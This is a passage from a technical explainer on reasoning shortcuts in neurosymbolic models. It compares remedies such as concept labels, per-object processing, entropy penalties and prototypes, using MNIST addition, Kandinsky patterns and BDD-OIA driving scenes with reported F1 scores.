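Concept supervision adds a loss term that penalises wrong concepts on labelled images. Marconato and colleagues derive its effect on the count for a network that receives all inputs at once. If $M$ combinations share a label and annotators supply the concepts for $\nu$ of them, $M^{M-\nu}$ maps remain for that label. If the network must also keep different combinations apart, $(M-\nu)!$ remain. In the driving example, three combinations mean "stop":

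| "Stop" combinations with concept labels | Maps left | Maps left if combinations must stay distinct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 6 |
| 1 | 9 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

Supervision is the most direct remedy, but these counts also show why it can require many labels. A flexible network may be right on every labelled combination and wrong on the others, and 21 yes-or-no concepts have about 2.1 million combinations. A network that reads each object separately needs fewer labels, because a label for a 4 then applies wherever a 4 appears.

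Marra and colleagues point out that using concept labels also gives up an advertised strength of neurosymbolic systems, the ability to learn concepts from final labels alone. As one alternative, they suggest letting users correct individual concept predictions, which works only if people can judge the concepts. Labels from foundation models are cheaper, but they can be wrong even for simple shapes and colours. Choosing which images to label also helps, as the experiment with 50 requests guided by BEARS showed.

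### Processing each object separately

Changing the form of the network requires no extra labels. If the same network reads each digit separately, it cannot swap the left and right digits or use one to compensate for an error in the other. In the earlier experiments, this removed every shortcut from full digit addition. For the XOR of three bits, Marconato and colleagues found a shortcut in every model that lacked this separation and in none that had it.

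A system that works with real images must first find the objects. For street scenes, it needs bounding boxes or segmentations, and a detector that supplies them adds its own errors.

Separation also cannot distinguish two labels that have the same consequences. Suppose a detector crops every object in the driving example, and a classifier labels each crop as a red light, a pedestrian or neither. The classifier can label red lights as either red lights or pedestrians, and can do the same with pedestrians, without changing the car's decision. Four maps therefore remain, and three are wrong.

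In the Kandinsky patterns experiments of *Right for the Right Reasons*, a detector cut out each coloured shape, and separate networks classified its shape and its colour. This separation did little on its own, but it made concept labels much more useful. Without labels, the concept F1 score was only 0.20 to 0.25. Pretraining on a few labelled shapes and their altered copies raised it to 0.90 or 0.91, while a single network for shape and colour, pretrained in the same way, reached only 0.56 to 0.58.

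### Remedies that need no concept labels

Several other remedies change the training objective without asking anyone to label concepts. The limits in this table come mostly from the overview by Marconato and colleagues:

| Remedy | What it rewards | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy maximisation | using all concept values about equally often | has no proven effect on the count; misleading when some concepts are rare |
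| Smoothing | less confident concept predictions | a network can split its probability between two readings that both fit the label; conflicts with reconstruction and concept labels |
| Reconstruction | concepts from which a second network can redraw the input | allows concepts to exchange names; difficult for complex scenes |
| Contrastive learning | the same concepts for altered copies of an image, different ones for other images | has no formal guarantee; an alteration such as rotation can change what the image shows |
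| Abductive pseudo-labels | concepts that a reasoner infers from the final label | the reasoner may choose the wrong explanation |

Even–odd addition, the task with only 16 digit pairs, shows how far these remedies can go. The even digits occur in the sums 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8, so the reading of 4 determines the readings of all the others. The reading of 9 does the same for the odd digits. Each can take six values, which gives 36 valid maps. (Marconato and colleagues count 7 × 7 = 49, but solving the equations gives six solutions for each half.)

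One of these maps uses only three digits. It labels 0 and 5 as 2; 1, 2, 6 and 7 as 4; and 3, 4, 8 and 9 as 6. Every training sum is correct even though every digit is mislabelled. In the 2023 experiments, DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks learned shortcuts that used only three digits.

If all ten digits must have different readings, only two maps remain. One is correct, and the other adds 5 to every digit below 5 and subtracts 5 from the rest. Reconstruction and entropy penalties can therefore help prevent merged digits, but ruling out the wrong map takes a label for a single digit. Labels for the 4s and 9s should be enough without any penalty, since those two readings determine all the others.

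Training did not go so smoothly. These are the digit F1 scores that Marconato and colleagues obtained, in percent, with networks that read each digit separately:

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Labels for 4 and 9 | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy and labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
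| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

The count covers networks that fit all the labels perfectly, but training can stop well short of that. DeepProbLog still misclassified 4s and 9s even with labels for them. In Logic Tensor Networks, the concept labels interfered with the rest of the objective, and the best weight for them was only 0.01. The models trained with a semantic loss did learn to recognize 4 and 9, but they predict the sum with an extra neural layer, which can probably compensate for errors on the other digits.

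A low count is thus necessary for confidence in the concepts, but a method also has to find the right solution. Entropy seems to have helped by keeping the networks away from the three-digit solutions, so the labels could then determine the names.

### Prototypes

Labelling all the 4s and 9s requires about 3,360 labels if the 16 pairs are equally common among the 6,720 training examples. Andolfi and Giunchiglia, in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used only ten labelled images, one for each digit.

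Their method relies on *prototypes*. A network $f$ turns each image into a vector, and the prototype $p_c$ of a concept is the average vector of its labelled examples. With a single example, the prototype is simply that image's vector. The probability of a concept depends on how close a new image is to each prototype:

$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-\lVert f(x) - p_c\rVert^2)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(-\lVert f(x) - p_{c'}\rVert^2)}.$$

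If there are only two concepts and an image's squared distances from their prototypes are 1 and 3, the closer concept gets a probability of $1/(1 + e^{-2}) \approx 0.88$. DeepProbLog, a semantic loss or a Logic Tensor Network then uses these probabilities as usual. Training improves $f$ by applying the rules to unlabelled images and, if there are enough labelled examples to hold some back, by classifying the held-back examples.

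Andolfi and Giunchiglia attribute the benefit to the way training updates an image's vector, which takes into account its similarity to each prototype as well as the rules. But an ordinary softmax layer has a very similar update. Expanding the squared distance gives

$$-\lVert f(x) - p_c\rVert^2 = 2\,p_c \cdot f(x) - \lVert p_c\rVert^2 - \lVert f(x)\rVert^2,$$

and the last term cancels because it is the same for every concept. A prototype classifier is therefore a softmax layer with weights $2p_c$ and offsets $-\lVert p_c\rVert^2$. The important difference is probably where the weights come from. Ordinary training can choose any weights that satisfy the rules, whereas here the labelled images determine them. To read 4s as 6s, the network would have to place most 4s closer to the labelled 6 than to the labelled 4.

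The paper also proves that one labelled image per concept can reduce the count as much as labelling every image of that concept. The proof assumes that all images of a concept lie closest to the same prototype, and that different concepts have different prototypes. This assumption already excludes every shortcut that merges concepts. It is plausible for handwritten digits but much less plausible for a concept such as "the road is clear".

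On even–odd addition, the results were very good. The table compares several uses of the same ten labelled images by their digit F1 scores. All but the prototypes also had altered copies of the images, such as rotated ones:

| Use of the labelled images | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Pretraining | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Pretraining, then continued supervision | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
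| A round of pretraining before every epoch | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.19 |
| Prototypes | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Prototypes were the only option that worked well with all three systems, but they used a different convolutional network from the other rows, which may explain some of the gain. With the semantic loss, repeated pretraining did almost as well.

On the Kandinsky patterns, prototypes recognised concepts only slightly better than pretraining did, scoring 0.90 to 0.94 compared with 0.90 or 0.91. The final answers improved more. With DeepProbLog, their F1 score rose from 0.80 to 0.99.

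The method depends on having an example of every concept. Andolfi and Giunchiglia also tested it with no examples for some Kandinsky concepts, placing the prototypes for those concepts at random around the average of the known ones. DeepProbLog's concept score fell from 0.94 to 0.65 when one concept had no examples and to 0.42 when two had none.

### Results on real driving scenes

These remedies have worked far less well on BDD-OIA, the collection of dashcam scenes with 21 concepts. Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on it with concept labels for about 16,000 scenes, or roughly 340,000 yes-or-no judgements. The F1 scores are in percent:

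| Training | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| With entropy | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| With concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| With both | 68.3 | 61.7 |

Concept labels brought a large improvement at a small cost in predicting actions, but the concepts remained far from reliable.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled only 126 scenes, which took 2,646 judgements. With prototypes, DeepProbLog's concept F1 score rose from 0.08 to 0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Concept collapse fell from 0.82 to 0.35, so the network used many more combinations of concepts. But the F1 score for actions dropped from 0.61 to 0.41. The two papers report very different concept scores for DeepProbLog without any remedy, so their figures are not directly comparable. Marconato and colleagues report in their overview that neither concept supervision nor prototypes removed all the shortcuts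 on this dataset.

The labels cause part of the difficulty. Only 116 of 16,080 training scenes, or 0.7%, are labelled as having a person as an obstacle. Andolfi and Giunchiglia show two scenes with pedestrians crossing the road. Annotators marked a person as present in the scene where the car stopped for the pedestrians, but not in the one where it stopped for a red light. The label therefore means "a person is the reason for stopping", which is narrower than its name. A network that learned it perfectly would still be unsafe in the ambulance, which also has to notice pedestrians at a red light.

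More annotation of the same kind wouldn't fix this. Annotators would have to mark everyone on the road, regardless of what the car did. Some labels, such as one for a rider who is already far away, also depend on earlier frames, so a network that receives a single image cannot learn them reliably.

### Choosing a remedy

If a detector can isolate the objects, it makes sense to start by processing them separately, because this needs no concept labels. A designer can then count the remaining shortcuts, or search for one, before paying for annotation. In the digit example, the designer would find that products still leave two pairs of digits interchangeable and that adding one sum would resolve both pairs.

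If the rules can change or a second task is available, the best addition separates the concepts whose confusion would do harm. The ambulance's decisions are a good choice even though they leave three shortcuts, because none affects *Pedestrian*. Comparing the sizes of digits is a weaker addition because it leaves 15 readings of the original two sums.

When only a few labels per concept are available, prototypes are the best option here for concepts that look distinct, such as digits. The BDD-OIA results give little reason to expect prototypes to be enough for rare or context-dependent concepts. If more labels can be collected, it is better to collect them for the concepts that matter most and for images on which differently trained networks disagree. In either case, some labelled images should be kept out of training, because a concept's accuracy on its training labels is weak evidence of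 its accuracy on new images.

Entropy, reconstruction or contrastive learning may keep concepts from merging even without concept labels. If the concepts stay separate, a few labelled examples can later show which output belongs to which name, and renaming the outputs then corrects the grounding. Without those examples, two names that the rules treat alike remain interchangeable.
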